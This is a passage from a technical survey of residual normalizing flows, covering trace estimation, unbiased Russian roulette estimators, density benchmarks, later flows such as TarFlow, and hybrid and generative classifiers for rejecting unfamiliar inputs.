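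A small matrix shows the convergence. Let J have the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3). The traces of its first four powers are 0.8, 0.38, 0.2 and 0.1106, so the partial sums are

0.8, 0.61, 0.677, 0.649

The determinant of I + J is 1.5 × 1.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.93, and its logarithm is 0.6575. The sum of the first four terms of the power series is within 0.009 of this value.

The eigenvalue limit also keeps a block's contribution to the log-likelihood, its log-determinant, between d ln(1 − L) and d ln(1 + L). Since L is below 1, expansion in a single block can raise the log-likelihood by less than one bit per dimension, and a larger increase requires several blocks.

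### Estimating the traces with random vectors

Computing tr(J) exactly takes about d evaluations of g, because each diagonal entry requires its own derivative. The higher terms require powers of J, and hence the whole matrix. Behrmann and colleagues avoid both computations by using vector–Jacobian products. Reverse-mode differentiation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can produce the row vector vᵀJ for any chosen v in about the time it takes to evaluate g. Repeating this with each result gives vᵀJ², vᵀJ³, and so on.

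These products are enough to estimate a trace. For any matrix A, the number vᵀAv is the sum of A_ij v_i v_j over all rows i and columns j. Suppose the entries of v are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and uncorrelated with one another. Then v_i v_j averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal survives:

E[vᵀAv] = A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A_dd = tr(A)

This is Hutchinson's trace estimator. In the example above, let each entry of v be +1 or −1 with equal probability. For v = (1, 1), the product vᵀJ is (0.6, 0.5), and multiplying by v gives 1.1. For v = (1, −1), the result is 0.5. The other two choices repeat these values, so the average is 0.8, which is the trace. The same v can be used to estimate tr(J²) for the next term. For v = (1, 1), multiplying (0.6, 0.5) by J gives (0.35, 0.27), and multiplying that by v gives an estimate of 0.62. The true value is 0.38.

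Behrmann and colleagues draw v from a standard Gaussian, which gives the right average but more scatter than random signs. In the example, the standard deviation of the estimate of tr(J) is 0.88 with a Gaussian and 0.30 with random signs. In high dimensions, the errors partly cancel. For a CIFAR-10 image and a block with L = 0.9, a single Gaussian vector estimates tr(J) with a standard deviation of at most 71, or 0.033 bits per dimension. Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over many images and steps. For one image, however, an error of 71 in the log-likelihood changes the density by a factor of about 10³⁰. Scoring individual images may therefore require averaging over many random vectors.

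### The bias from stopping early

Random vectors do not shorten the series. Behrmann and colleagues trained with its first ten terms on MNIST and its first five on CIFAR-10. Bounding every omitted trace by dLᵏ gives a limit on the error after n terms:

error ≤ d · [−ln(1 − L) − (L + L²/2 + … + Lⁿ/n)]

For L = 0.9 and five terms, the bracket is 2.303 − 1.830 ≈ 0.472, and dividing by ln 2 gives an error of at most 0.68 bits per dimension. For L = 0.5 and the same number of terms, the error is at most 0.007. These bounds are per block, and errors can add up across blocks. Guaranteeing an error below 0.0001 bits per dimension in one block takes 11 terms at L = 0.5 and about 70 at L = 0.9.

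The bound is pessimistic because it is reached only if every eigenvalue equals −L, which means that the block shrinks every direction as much as it can. Maximum likelihood training discourages that. Behrmann and colleagues computed the log-determinant by brute force for 1,000 test examples and found that five to ten terms brought the bias below 0.001 bits per dimension. They considered this sufficient, since papers usually report two decimal places. Even with five terms, computing the log-determinant increased the time for a training pass from 0.57 to 1.88 seconds. A Glow model with the same number of layers and channels took 0.72 seconds.

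The truncated series may not be a safe training objective even if its bias is small in one trained model. After five terms, the first omitted term for a real eigenvalue λ is −λ⁶/6. If λ is negative, all later terms are negative too, and if λ is positive, they alternate in sign and shrink. In both cases the truncated sum is too high, and the excess grows with the size of λ. Training on this sum can therefore improve the reported likelihood by moving the network towards Jacobians for which the estimate is wrong.

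Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, observed such a failure. They trained a larger i-ResNet on CIFAR-10 that kept the image at full resolution in its early blocks instead of immediately rearranging it into a smaller grid with more channels. Within 50 epochs, the truncated estimate fell below 0.8 bits per dimension, far better than any flow had achieved, while the true value oscillated above 3.66 and seemed never to converge. Because their CIFAR-10 architecture has about 50 blocks, an average bias of 0.06 per block is enough to produce this gap of nearly 3 bits per dimension.

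Loosening the limit on the layers increases the possible truncation error. With the original coefficient of c = 0.9, a block's L is at most 0.729, and the error after five terms is at most 0.10 bits per dimension per block. Chen and colleagues wanted to raise the coefficient to 0.98 to make the blocks more flexible. L can then reach 0.94, and the bound on the error rises to 1.2 bits. With a fixed number of terms, a more expressive network would therefore have a less trustworthy likelihood.

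### Random truncation removes the bias

Chen and colleagues' solution, which defines the Residual Flow, is to stop the series at a random term and give greater weight to the later terms that it does reach. The technique dates from the 1950s and goes by the name of Russian roulette. Its simplest version always computes the first term and then flips a coin. With probability q, the computation stops. Otherwise, it computes the rest and divides it by 1 − q. Flipping the coin again after every term gives the estimate

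Δ₁/P(N ≥ 1) + Δ₂/P(N ≥ 2) + … + Δ_n/P(N ≥ n)

where Δ_k is the k-th term of the series, n is the random number of terms, and P(N ≥ k) is the probability of getting as far as term k.

This estimate is unbiased because term k enters the sum with probability P(N ≥ k) and is then weighted by 1/P(N ≥ k), so its average contribution is exactly Δ_k. Adding up these averages gives the full infinite series. This step exchanges an average with an infinite sum, which requires the absolute values of the terms to have a finite average total. Here |vᵀJᵏv| is at most Lᵏ‖v‖², and ‖v‖² averages d, so the total is at most d(L + L²/2 + L³/3 + …) = −d ln(1 − L), which is finite. The only condition on the random stopping point N is that every number of terms has a positive probability.

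In the two-dimensional example, using a fair coin gives the estimate 0.8 with probability 1/2, 0.42 with probability 1/4, 0.687 with probability 1/8, 0.465 with probability 1/16, and so on. None of these estimates is exactly right, but their average, weighted by probability, is the correct value, 0.6575. Chen and colleagues always compute two terms and use the fair coin for the rest, which takes four terms on average. Behrmann and colleagues needed five to ten for their biased estimate.

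Stopping at a random point adds noise to the estimate. With a fair coin, each further term is half as likely to appear and has twice the weight. The squared weight grows fourfold while the probability halves, so the variance stays finite only if the squared terms shrink by at least half each time. This condition fails if J has an eigenvalue larger than √0.5, or about 0.71, in magnitude. Ahn and colleagues note that the variance becomes infinite above a similar threshold, which depends on the distribution of the stopping point. Residual Flows allow L to reach 0.94, so their design does not guarantee a finite variance. However, Chen and colleagues reported that they never had to tune the stopping distribution, which suggests that the eigenvalues of trained blocks' Jacobians usually stay well below the threshold.

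### Gradients, memory and the LipSwish activation

Training also needs the gradient of the log-determinant with respect to the network's weights θ. Differentiating the series directly requires storing the intermediate results of every term in memory, for every block. Because the number of terms is random, an unusually large draw could exhaust the memory and halt training.

Chen and colleagues instead differentiate first and expand afterwards. The derivative of ln(1 + a) is 1/(1 + a), and the matrix version is

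∂/∂θ ln det(I + J) = tr((I + J)⁻¹ ∂J/∂θ), with (I + J)⁻¹ = I − J + J² − J³ + …

The inverse expands as a Neumann series, the matrix form of 1/(1 + a) = 1 − a + a² − …. Its terms also shrink geometrically, so Russian roulette and random vectors work here too. The computation first builds the row vector wᵀ = vᵀ(I − J + J² − …), with the roulette weights on its terms, and treats it as a constant. It then differentiates the number wᵀJv. Because the series itself is not differentiated, memory use no longer depends on the number of terms.

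The memory needed for the log-determinants can also be made independent of the number of blocks. The training objective adds the log-determinants together, so the program can compute the gradient of each one during the forward pass and immediately discard the intermediate results. The Gaussian term still requires as much memory as training an ordinary residual network. Chen and colleagues trained on 256 × 256 photographs of celebrity faces using 4 graphics processors with three images on each, whereas Glow had used 40 with one image on each.

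The activation function needed attention too. The likelihood contains first derivatives of the network, so its gradient contains second derivatives. ReLU has no second derivative at zero and a second derivative of 0 elsewhere. Behrmann and colleagues used ELU, whose slope is exactly 1 for all positive inputs. ELU therefore uses the full slope that the Lipschitz limit allows, but its second derivative is zero there, and the log-determinant sends no gradient through that unit. Chen and colleagues wanted a function whose slope never exceeds 1 and whose second derivative does not vanish where the slope is close to 1. They started from Swish, z·σ(βz), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and β is a positive number learned in training. Its slope reaches about 1.1, so they divided by that number:

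LipSwish(z) = z·σ(βz)/1.1

### In what sense the likelihood is exact

Surveys commonly describe normalizing flows as having exact likelihoods, as does *Normalizing Flow Maps*. The likelihood of a residual flow is exactly defined. Once the weights are fixed, the change-of-variables formula assigns one density to each image, and a computer could calculate it by brute force in about d³ steps per block. A variational autoencoder, another common density model, gives only a lower bound on its likelihood.

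In practice, though, users of a residual flow work with a sampled estimate of the likelihood. In Behrmann and colleagues' comparison of invertible networks, Real NVP and Glow have an exact likelihood, but the i-ResNet and FFJORD do not. FFJORD, a flow that moves its input continuously, also estimates traces with random vectors. Its estimate of the log-determinant is unbiased, unlike the i-ResNet's. The Residual Flow's estimate is unbiased too, but its likelihood is still not exact.

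An unbiased estimate of the log-likelihood is correct on average over the random draws, but a single draw can be far off. Exponentiating the estimate also gives a biased estimate of the density. For example, if the true log-likelihood is 0 and the estimate is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the average is correct, but the corresponding densities are 0.37 and 2.72, which average 1.54 instead of 1.

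With enough computation, the estimates become very precise. For their published scores, Behrmann and colleagues chose the number of terms from the error bound and averaged over random vectors until the tolerance was 0.0002 bits per dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a factor of about 1.5 in density. Chen and colleagues computed 20 terms and used roulette for the remainder, which made the scatter of their test score negligible. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is far larger than these errors. If a residual flow ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones by that much, estimation error is not the cause, provided that whoever computed the scores took similar care.

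### Density benchmarks

Researchers compared these models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two versions of ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs that they shrank to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The scores are in bits per dimension, so lower is better:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | ImageNet 64 | ImageNet 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real NVP | 3.49 | 1.06 | 3.98 | 4.28 |
| i-ResNet | 3.45 | 1.06 | – | – |
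| FFJORD | 3.40 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Glow | 3.35 | 1.05 | 3.81 | 4.09 |
| Residual Flow | 3.28 | 0.97 | 3.76 | 4.01 |
| i-DenseNet | 3.25 | – | – | 3.98 |
| Monotone Flow | 3.22 | 0.93 | 3.73 | 3.96 |

The i-ResNet scored worse than Glow on CIFAR-10, which Behrmann and colleagues attributed mainly to their biased estimator. The Residual Flow scored 0.07 bits per dimension better than Glow, with 25.2 million parameters to Glow's 44.2 million. This difference means that the Residual Flow assigns a typical test image a density about 10⁶⁵ times as high as Glow does.

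Chen and colleagues' ablation, which changes one component at a time, only partly supports bias as the explanation. In the original architecture with ELU, the unbiased estimator improved the CIFAR-10 score from 3.45 to 3.40, still behind Glow. Keeping the full resolution in the early blocks lowered it to 3.32, and LipSwish lowered it further to 3.28. The larger architecture contributed more than the estimator did directly, but it failed with the truncated series. The unbiased estimate therefore helped mostly by making a better network trainable.

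The table includes only models that add uniform noise to the pixels. Variational dequantization, in which a second network learns what noise to add, gives better scores. The coupling flow Flow++ reaches 3.29 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and about 3.08 with learned noise. This improvement is larger than all the differences between the Residual Flow and its successors, so a fair comparison has to use the same type of noise for every model.

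Models with better likelihoods did not always generate better images. Chen and colleagues also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained classifier's features on generated and real images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the Residual Flow scored 46.37, Glow 46.90 and the i-ResNet 65.01. The Residual Flow's samples looked more coherent overall than those of Flow++ with learned noise, even though Flow++ had the better likelihood.

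### Later residual designs

In *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish*, Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai (2021) changed the network g inside each block so that every layer outputs its input together with the features it computes from that input. If neither part can stretch distances, the two together can stretch them by at most √(1² + 1²) = √2, so dividing by √2 restores the limit. The weight given to each part is learned during training. They also applied LipSwish to both z and −z, so that an input in the flat tail of one copy falls on the steep side of the other. The general rule would require dividing this pair by √2 as well, but they calculated directly that dividing by 1.004 is enough, which preserves more of the signal. With almost the same number of parameters as the Residual Flow, their i-DenseNet improved the CIFAR-10 score by 0.03 bits per dimension.

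Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Normalizing Flows*, turned to the limit on each block's slope. They first measured what it costs. A small residual flow scored 3.469 on CIFAR-10 with c = 0.9 and 3.820 with c = 0.6, a much larger difference than any in the history of successor designs. Their own block, the ImpFlow, applies one residual block and then the inverse of another. It maps x to the z that solves

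x + g₁(x) = z + g₂(z)

Its log-determinant is the difference between the log-determinants of the two residual blocks, so the same series and estimators apply. Finding z requires an iterative solver even in the forward direction.

In one dimension, a residual block has a slope below 2, while the inverse of a residual block can have any slope above 1/2, so an ImpFlow can stretch by any factor. Lu and colleagues proved that a single ImpFlow block can represent functions that a residual flow of fixed depth cannot approximate. For instance, if a function of a suitable kind stretches all distances within a ball of radius 1 at least a hundredfold, a residual flow with six blocks must be wrong by at least ½ × (100 − 2⁶) = 18 somewhere in the ball. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the ImpFlow was better by only 0.017 bits per dimension at c = 0.9 and 0.006 at c = 0.6.

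Ahn and colleagues dispute that the ImpFlow is more expressive under realistic conditions. If L is fixed at 0.9, a residual block has slopes from 0.1 to 1.9, and its inverse has slopes from 0.53 to 10. In both cases, the largest slope is 19 times the smallest, and multiplying the residual block by a constant turns one range into the other. They proved the same equivalence in any number of dimensions. Lu and colleagues' theorem is still correct, because it lets L come arbitrarily close to 1. But the variance of the roulette estimator prevents that in practice, so Ahn and colleagues' argument describes trained models better. It is also consistent with the small measured gain.

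Their own Monotone Flow, built from the implicit blocks described earlier, changes the range of slopes. At L = 0.9, its largest slope is 361 times its smallest. In their ablation on CIFAR-10, an i-DenseNet scored 3.252. The monotone block alone improved this to 3.229, a new activation function alone to 3.243, and both together to 3.215. Each score comes from a single training run, but the gains appeared on all four image collections they tested.

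Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri (2021), in *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention*, reported larger changes. They added attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, and rescaled them so that g remained a contraction. An i-DenseNet with attention scored 3.14 on CIFAR-10, and one version of the Residual Flow with attention scored 3.05. But that version did worse than the ordinary Residual Flow on MNIST (1.14 against 0.97), and another version did worse on CIFAR-10 (3.34 against 3.28). Their published algorithm cuts the series off after a fixed number of terms. Because a truncated estimate can be far from the true value, the low scores would need to be confirmed with an unbiased estimate.

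### Residual flows beside the flows of 2025 and 2026

According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in normalizing flows declined around 2021 and 2022 because diffusion models and transformers generated better images. Interest revived with TarFlow, which Zhai, Zhang and colleagues at Apple introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024). TarFlow computes its log-determinant from a triangular Jacobian, the method that residual flows were meant to make unnecessary.

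TarFlow cuts an image into small patches and arranges them in a sequence. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, reads the earlier patches and computes a shift μ and a log-scale α for each number in the next patch z:

new z = (z − μ) · exp(−α)

Since μ and α depend only on earlier patches, the Jacobian is triangular and the log-determinant is minus the sum of the α values. Computing it requires no series or random vectors. The next layer reads the patches in reverse order, so information eventually flows both ways. *STARFlow* (2025) compares each layer to next-token prediction in language models. The transformer can be arbitrarily large because there is no need to invert it or limit its slopes.

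On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, TarFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension. Zhai and colleagues list 3.81 for Glow and 3.31 for flow matching, a way of training continuous flows, but no score for a residual flow. The best residual flow score is 3.73, from the Monotone Flow. Ahn and colleagues caution that two versions of the shrunken ImageNet exist, so figures from different papers may not be strictly comparable. Still, the gap of about 0.74 between TarFlow and the Monotone Flow is more than 20 times the improvement from the Residual Flow to the Monotone Flow.

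TarFlow's log-determinant is exact, but its inverse can be numerically unstable. When Zhai and colleagues trained it with the narrow uniform noise used in likelihood benchmarks, generating images caused constant numerical problems and produced nothing sensible. They had to train with wider Gaussian noise to get good images. Generation is also sequential, because each patch depends on the ones before it. A 64 × 64 pixel image with 2 × 2 patches takes 1,024 steps in each of eight layers.

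Later work has mostly pursued image quality. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) describes how STARFlow puts most of its capacity into one deep block and adds a few shallow ones for detail. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept TarFlow's likelihood objective and added a denoising stage to generation. *SRC-Flow* (2026) reports FID scores on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels of 4.69 for TarFlow, 3.32 for the denoising version, 2.40 for STARFlow and 1.65 for SRC-Flow. STARFlow and SRC-Flow model a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, so their densities are not directly comparable with the pixel scores above.

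Continuous flows are more closely related to residual flows, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents them as what residual flows lead to. Suppose each block takes only a small step, x + h·f(x), and there are 1/h blocks. Each log-determinant is then h·tr(J) − h²·tr(J²)/2 + …, where J is now the Jacobian of f. Summed over all the blocks, the first term approaches a finite integral, while the others vanish as h shrinks. In the limit, the path of x follows a differential equation, and the change in log-density along it is the integral of the trace. No series has to be truncated, and the Lipschitz constant of f doesn't have to be below 1, because h·f becomes a contraction once h is small enough. Estimating the trace still requires random vectors, and a numerical solver has to compute the path.

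Flow matching fits the velocity f by least squares and never evaluates the likelihood during training, as *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) explains. Computing a density afterwards requires solving the differential equation for each image. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) presents a method meant to do this in one to eight steps. Others have built flow maps to sample in a few steps, but according to *Normalizing Flow Maps*, evaluating their likelihood still takes a lot of computation. The paper mentions auxiliary networks that predict the change in density as an alternative.

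Residual flows now appear mainly as teaching material. *Lecture Notes on Normalizing Flows for Lattice Quantum Field Theories* (2025) derives the trace series for physicists, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) covers the contraction condition and LipSwish. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) explains that the log-determinant of a general residual block is hard to compute, and that designs that make it easy usually restrict what the block can express. TarFlow has weakened the argument that such designs limit expressiveness by stacking very large transformers inside a restricted form.

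Hutchinson's estimator has stayed in use longer than the residual flow architecture. *MATCH* (2026) uses it, with a single random vector, to compute flow-matching likelihoods for detecting anomalies in the features of a pretrained network. Its density model scored 1.83 bits per dimension on those features, while a Real NVP baseline scored 160.5. Despite this worse score, the baseline detected anomalies better than some of the competing methods.

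## One network that classifies and rejects unfamiliar inputs

Bishop's rule needs both the density p(x) and the label probabilities p(y | x). Two separate networks could supply them, but a hybrid model computes both with one network. In *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built a hybrid model by putting a linear classifier on top of a normalizing flow. They used the coupling flow Glow for images and suggested that invertible residual networks might do better.

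### A linear classifier on invertible features

The flow f maps an input x to its latent vector z = f(x). The classifier computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The same z goes into the change-of-variables formula, so one forward pass gives both factors of the joint density of an input and its label:

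p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

p(y | x) = softmax(W f(x) + b)

A linear classifier is enough because the flow below it is highly nonlinear, and training adjusts the flow for both tasks at once. The flow is also invertible, so x can be recovered from z and the classifier has access to all the information in x.

The factorization lets the model learn from unlabelled data. Summing p(x, y) over all labels gives p(x), so an image without a label can still train the flow. With labels for only 1,000 MNIST digits, the error rate was 6.61%. Training on the remaining digits without their labels reduced it to 0.99%, compared with 0.73% when every digit had a label. The density accounts for only part of this improvement, because Nalisnick and colleagues also trained the model to make confident predictions for unlabelled digits and to keep those predictions stable under small changes to the image.

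### Why the density needs a small weight

Maximum likelihood training would maximize log p(y | x) + log p(x), summed over the training examples. Nalisnick and colleagues got better results by multiplying the second term by a constant λ:

J = Σ [log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)]

The two terms differ greatly in size. At 3.4 bits per dimension, a typical score for a flow on CIFAR-10, an image has a negative log-likelihood of 3.4 × 3,072 × ln 2, or about 7,240 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A classifier that gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1 has a loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Going from there to perfect classification would reduce the total loss by only as much as improving the density score by 0.0011 bits per dimension. At λ = 1, training therefore gives almost no priority to the labels.

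With λ = 1/d, where d is the number of input values, the density term falls to 7,240/3,072, or 2.36 nats, about the same as the 2.3 nats for the labels. An improvement of 0.1 bits per dimension then lowers the density term by 0.07 nats, about as much as the label term falls when the probability of the correct label rises from 0.93 to 1. The weight changes how strongly each term influences training, but p(x) still integrates to one because the flow ensures this for any parameter values.

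A smaller λ also changes the features. The log-determinant term encourages the flow to expand the space around training images, which makes z sensitive to small changes in x. Older regularization methods penalize this sensitivity in classifiers, so reducing λ moves the hybrid model closer to them.

### The rejection rule and its tests

The model applies Bishop's rule. Nalisnick and colleagues propose setting the threshold at the lowest density of any training example, minus an optional margin. For a rejected input, the model outputs the base rates p(y), the share of each label in the training data. If ten labels are equally common, each gets a probability of 0.1, and the output has the highest possible entropy, ln 10, or about 2.303.

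This threshold is lenient. If the flow fitted new digits as well as the 50,000 it was trained on, the rule would reject only about one new digit in 50,000. But a single outlier in the training set can lower the threshold for every later input.

In the first image test, the model was trained on MNIST digits, and the unfamiliar images came from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. A classifier trained without the density term had an error rate of 0.67% on digits but made very confident predictions on letters, with an average entropy of 0.130. With the density term at λ = 0.01/d, the error rate was 0.73%, and the density scores were 1.83 bits per dimension for digits and 5.84 for letters. The average entropy on letters rose to 2.300, so the rule must have rejected nearly all of them. A larger weight on the density term reduced accuracy, with an error rate of 2.22% at λ = 1/d.

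The second test used SVHN house numbers for training and CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images:

| Weight λ | Error on SVHN | SVHN, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | Entropy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 | 0.998 |
| 0.1/d | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 | 1.153 |
| 1/d | 5.23% | 2.40 | 6.16 | 1.677 |
| 10/d | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 | 2.143 |

At λ = 1/d, the average gap of 3.76 bits per dimension is about 8,000 nats per image, and the histograms of the two collections are clearly separate. The entropy result is weaker, with an average of only 1.677. Rejecting every photograph would have given an average close to 2.303, or slightly lower because some digits are more common than others on houses. If the accepted photographs had the same average entropy as under the plain classifier, 0.998, the rule rejected only about half of the photographs. The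 likely reason is the lenient threshold, since a few badly fitted house numbers would be enough to make the rule accept many photographs. A threshold that rejected 1% of the house numbers might have worked much better.

The third dataset was a table of flights, with eight attributes for each flight, and the task was to predict the flight's delay. The model trained on the first 5 million flights and was tested on the next 100,000, whose distribution was slightly different. The flow assigned lower densities to the test flights on the whole, so the densities reflected the change across a large group of flights. The two histograms do not show, however, that the density could identify individual flights with unreliable predictions.

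Nalisnick and colleagues also credit the density with improving the predictions, which they believe it did by detecting the shift. Their model's root mean squared error was 40.46, worse than the best earlier result of 38.38, but its negative log-likelihood for the delays was 5.07, compared with 6.91. A simpler possible explanation is that the earlier method was overconfident. A bell curve of the same width for every flight, matched to an error of 40.46, would score ln 40.46 + ½ ln 2π + ½, or 5.12, which is only slightly worse than the hybrid model's score.

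### The Bayesian version for regression

For regression, a linear model replaces the classifier and predicts a number, y = β·z plus noise. The Bayesian version treats the weights β as uncertain and gives them a Gaussian prior. If the noise is also Gaussian, the distribution of β given the data has an exact formula. The variance of a prediction then comes from both the noise and the remaining uncertainty about β.

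Suppose there is one feature, the prior and the noise both have variance 1, and all 99 training examples have z = 1. The variance of β falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. The variance of a prediction is 1 + 0.01z², which is 1.01 at z = 1 and 2 at z = 10, so the model is less certain far from the data. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this model is a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for regression, in which the similarity of two inputs is proportional to f(x)·f(x′).

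The extra variance depends only on z and vanishes at z = 0, where the Gaussian base density is highest. If the flow maps an unfamiliar input near z = 0, the extra variance is too small to flag it. The exact formula is not available for classification. The researchers did not put a prior on the flow's parameters, and they cite earlier evidence from decision problems that uncertainty in the last layer matters more than uncertainty in the features.

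### What the density term leaves out

The unfamiliar collection was the more complex one in both image tests, which suits the rule. Swapping the roles of SVHN and CIFAR-10 reverses the ranking. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report the same reversal for a flow trained on clothing and tested on digits. Nalisnick and colleagues concede that their rule may therefore fail in some settings, and call this a challenge for all deep hybrid models. When it fails, the unfamiliar image passes the threshold and the classifier labels it as if it were familiar. Better density estimation may not prevent this, since *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that even a perfect density would not guarantee detection.

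Even a density that ranked every input correctly would cover only part of a model's uncertainty. It does not measure ambiguity, as the Dirty-MNIST test showed. It can also be high where the classifier has had few labels to learn from, as in the semi-supervised experiment, where 49,000 unlabelled digits raised the density around themselves. The relation between inputs and labels may change while the inputs stay the same, as when a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, and p(x) cannot show this. Finally, the density comes from one trained flow and does not show how much the estimate would change if the flow were trained again.

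In *HybridFlow*, Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) also object that the earlier hybrid model does not separate aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) from epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge). Their model has a component for each. A flow learns the distribution of the answer given the input, p(y | x), and the spread of its samples measures aleatoric uncertainty. A second network makes the prediction 50 times with different units switched off at random, and the disagreement among the predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. When estimating distances from photographs of rooms, the model had a mean squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.057 for the predictor without any uncertainty estimate and 0.129 for a common alternative in which one network outputs both a prediction and its variance. But the flow does not provide p(x), so HybridFlow abandons Bishop's rule.

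### Residual and coupling blocks in joint training

Chen and colleagues tested whether the Residual Flow makes a better hybrid model than a coupling flow. They used the same overall architecture for both and attached a classifier that reads features from several depths of the network, whereas the earlier hybrid model used only the final output. They also tried coupling blocks with the learned mixing layers of Glow (1 × 1 convolutions). On CIFAR-10 the results were:

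| Blocks | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 1/d | Bits per dimension, λ = 1/d | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Bits per dimension, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 89.77% | 87.58% | 4.30 | 67.62% | 3.54 |
| Coupling with mixing | 90.82% | 87.96% | 4.09 | 67.38% | 3.47 |
| Residual | 91.78% | 90.47% | 3.62 | 70.32% | 3.39 |

The residual network was better on both measures at every weight, and it lost less at the intermediate weight, λ = 1/d. Its accuracy there was 1.3 percentage points lower than at λ = 0, compared with 2.2 for plain coupling blocks. Its density was 0.23 bits per dimension worse than at full weight, compared with 0.76 for the coupling network. The coupling networks also used ReLU and had no limit on their Lipschitz constants, so the comparison does not completely isolate the type of block, but it supports the original case for residual networks better than the separate classification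 and density benchmarks do.

Residual blocks do not remove the conflict between classification and density estimation. With the density term at full weight, accuracy fell to 70.32% on CIFAR-10 and 58.52% on SVHN. At λ = 1/d, the model scored 3.62 bits per dimension, much worse than the 3.28 a Residual Flow reaches when trained only to model density. That gap is larger than the one between Real NVP and the Residual Flow on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and density but did not test rejection, so their results do not show that the better hybrid model is also better at recognizing unfamiliar images.

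### Classifying with Bayes' rule

A flow can also classify without a separate classifier. A generative classifier learns a density p(x | y) for each label and obtains the label probabilities from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_k p(x | k) p(k)

The usual design has a single flow and gives each label its own Gaussian in the latent space, with centre μ_y. The log-determinant is the same for every label, so it cancels. If all the Gaussians have the same spread of 1, the term ‖z‖² cancels as well, and the score for label y is

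μ_y·z − ½‖μ_y‖² + log p(y)

This is linear in z, so the classifier has the same form as in the hybrid model, but the centres now also determine the density. For example, with two equally common labels centred at −1 and 1, an input at z = 0.5 belongs to the second label with probability 0.73. At z = 10 that probability is within a few billionths of 1, but the log-density is 40 nats lower than at the second label's centre, before adding the log-determinant. In principle, such a model can therefore assign nearly all the probability to one label and still give the input a density low enough to reject it.

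In practice, plain maximum likelihood training gives poor classifiers. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained a version of Glow this way and reached only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attribute the low accuracy to the same imbalance in size between the label term and the density term. Adding a classification term raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the density estimate from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension.

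Even accurate generative classifiers did not give images unusually low densities under wrong labels. A log-likelihood about 14 nats higher under "truck" than under each other label, such as "dog", is enough for a classifier to be 99.999% confident that a photograph shows a truck. The log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs differ from one another by far more than that, so the histograms of log-likelihoods under the correct label and under the most probable wrong label overlapped almost completely.

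Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the blends were far less likely than real digits, as they should be. On CIFAR-10, they were more likely than the photographs they came from, and the model classified them with high confidence. An attacker can exploit this by starting from an image of another class and moving towards the target image, to look for a slightly altered version of the target that gets the wrong label and also passes the density threshold. This attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST. The researchers also proved that, in high dimensions, a model can fit the true distribution arbitrarily closely, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still be open to undetectable attacks on about half of its inputs.

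### The information-bottleneck flow

*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) explains why the plain objective separates the labels so badly. Maximizing p(x | y) pulls each latent vector towards the centre of its own label but does not push it away from the other centres. The centres tend to move closer together, and the flow ends up modelling images in general.

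Their remedy starts from the information bottleneck, a principle that rewards features for information about the label and penalizes them for other information about the input. An invertible network seems unsuited to it, because z determines x exactly and the information between them is infinite. They therefore add Gaussian noise to each image, with a spread of about a quarter of one brightness step. This makes the information finite, and for small noise the quantity to minimize becomes, apart from a constant,

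−log p(x) − β log p(y | x)

where p(x) is now the density of the whole mixture of Gaussians. Dividing by β gives the hybrid objective with λ = 1/β. The principle thus leads back to the weighting that Nalisnick and colleagues had introduced because it worked, and β = 1 is the plain objective. The second term does push latent vectors away from the wrong centres.

They trained the same coupling network with several weights on CIFAR-10 and compared it with an ordinary residual network. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. For the AUROC, they used a score that flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. They used four kinds of unfamiliar image: CIFAR-10 photographs with rotated colours, CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, coloured line drawings, and small ImageNet photographs.

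| Training | Error | Bits per dimension | Calibration error | AUROC, average | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density only | – | 4.80 | – | 0.745 | 0.558 |
| Plain objective, λ = 1 | 61.75% | 4.81 | 4.17% | 0.739 | 0.558 |
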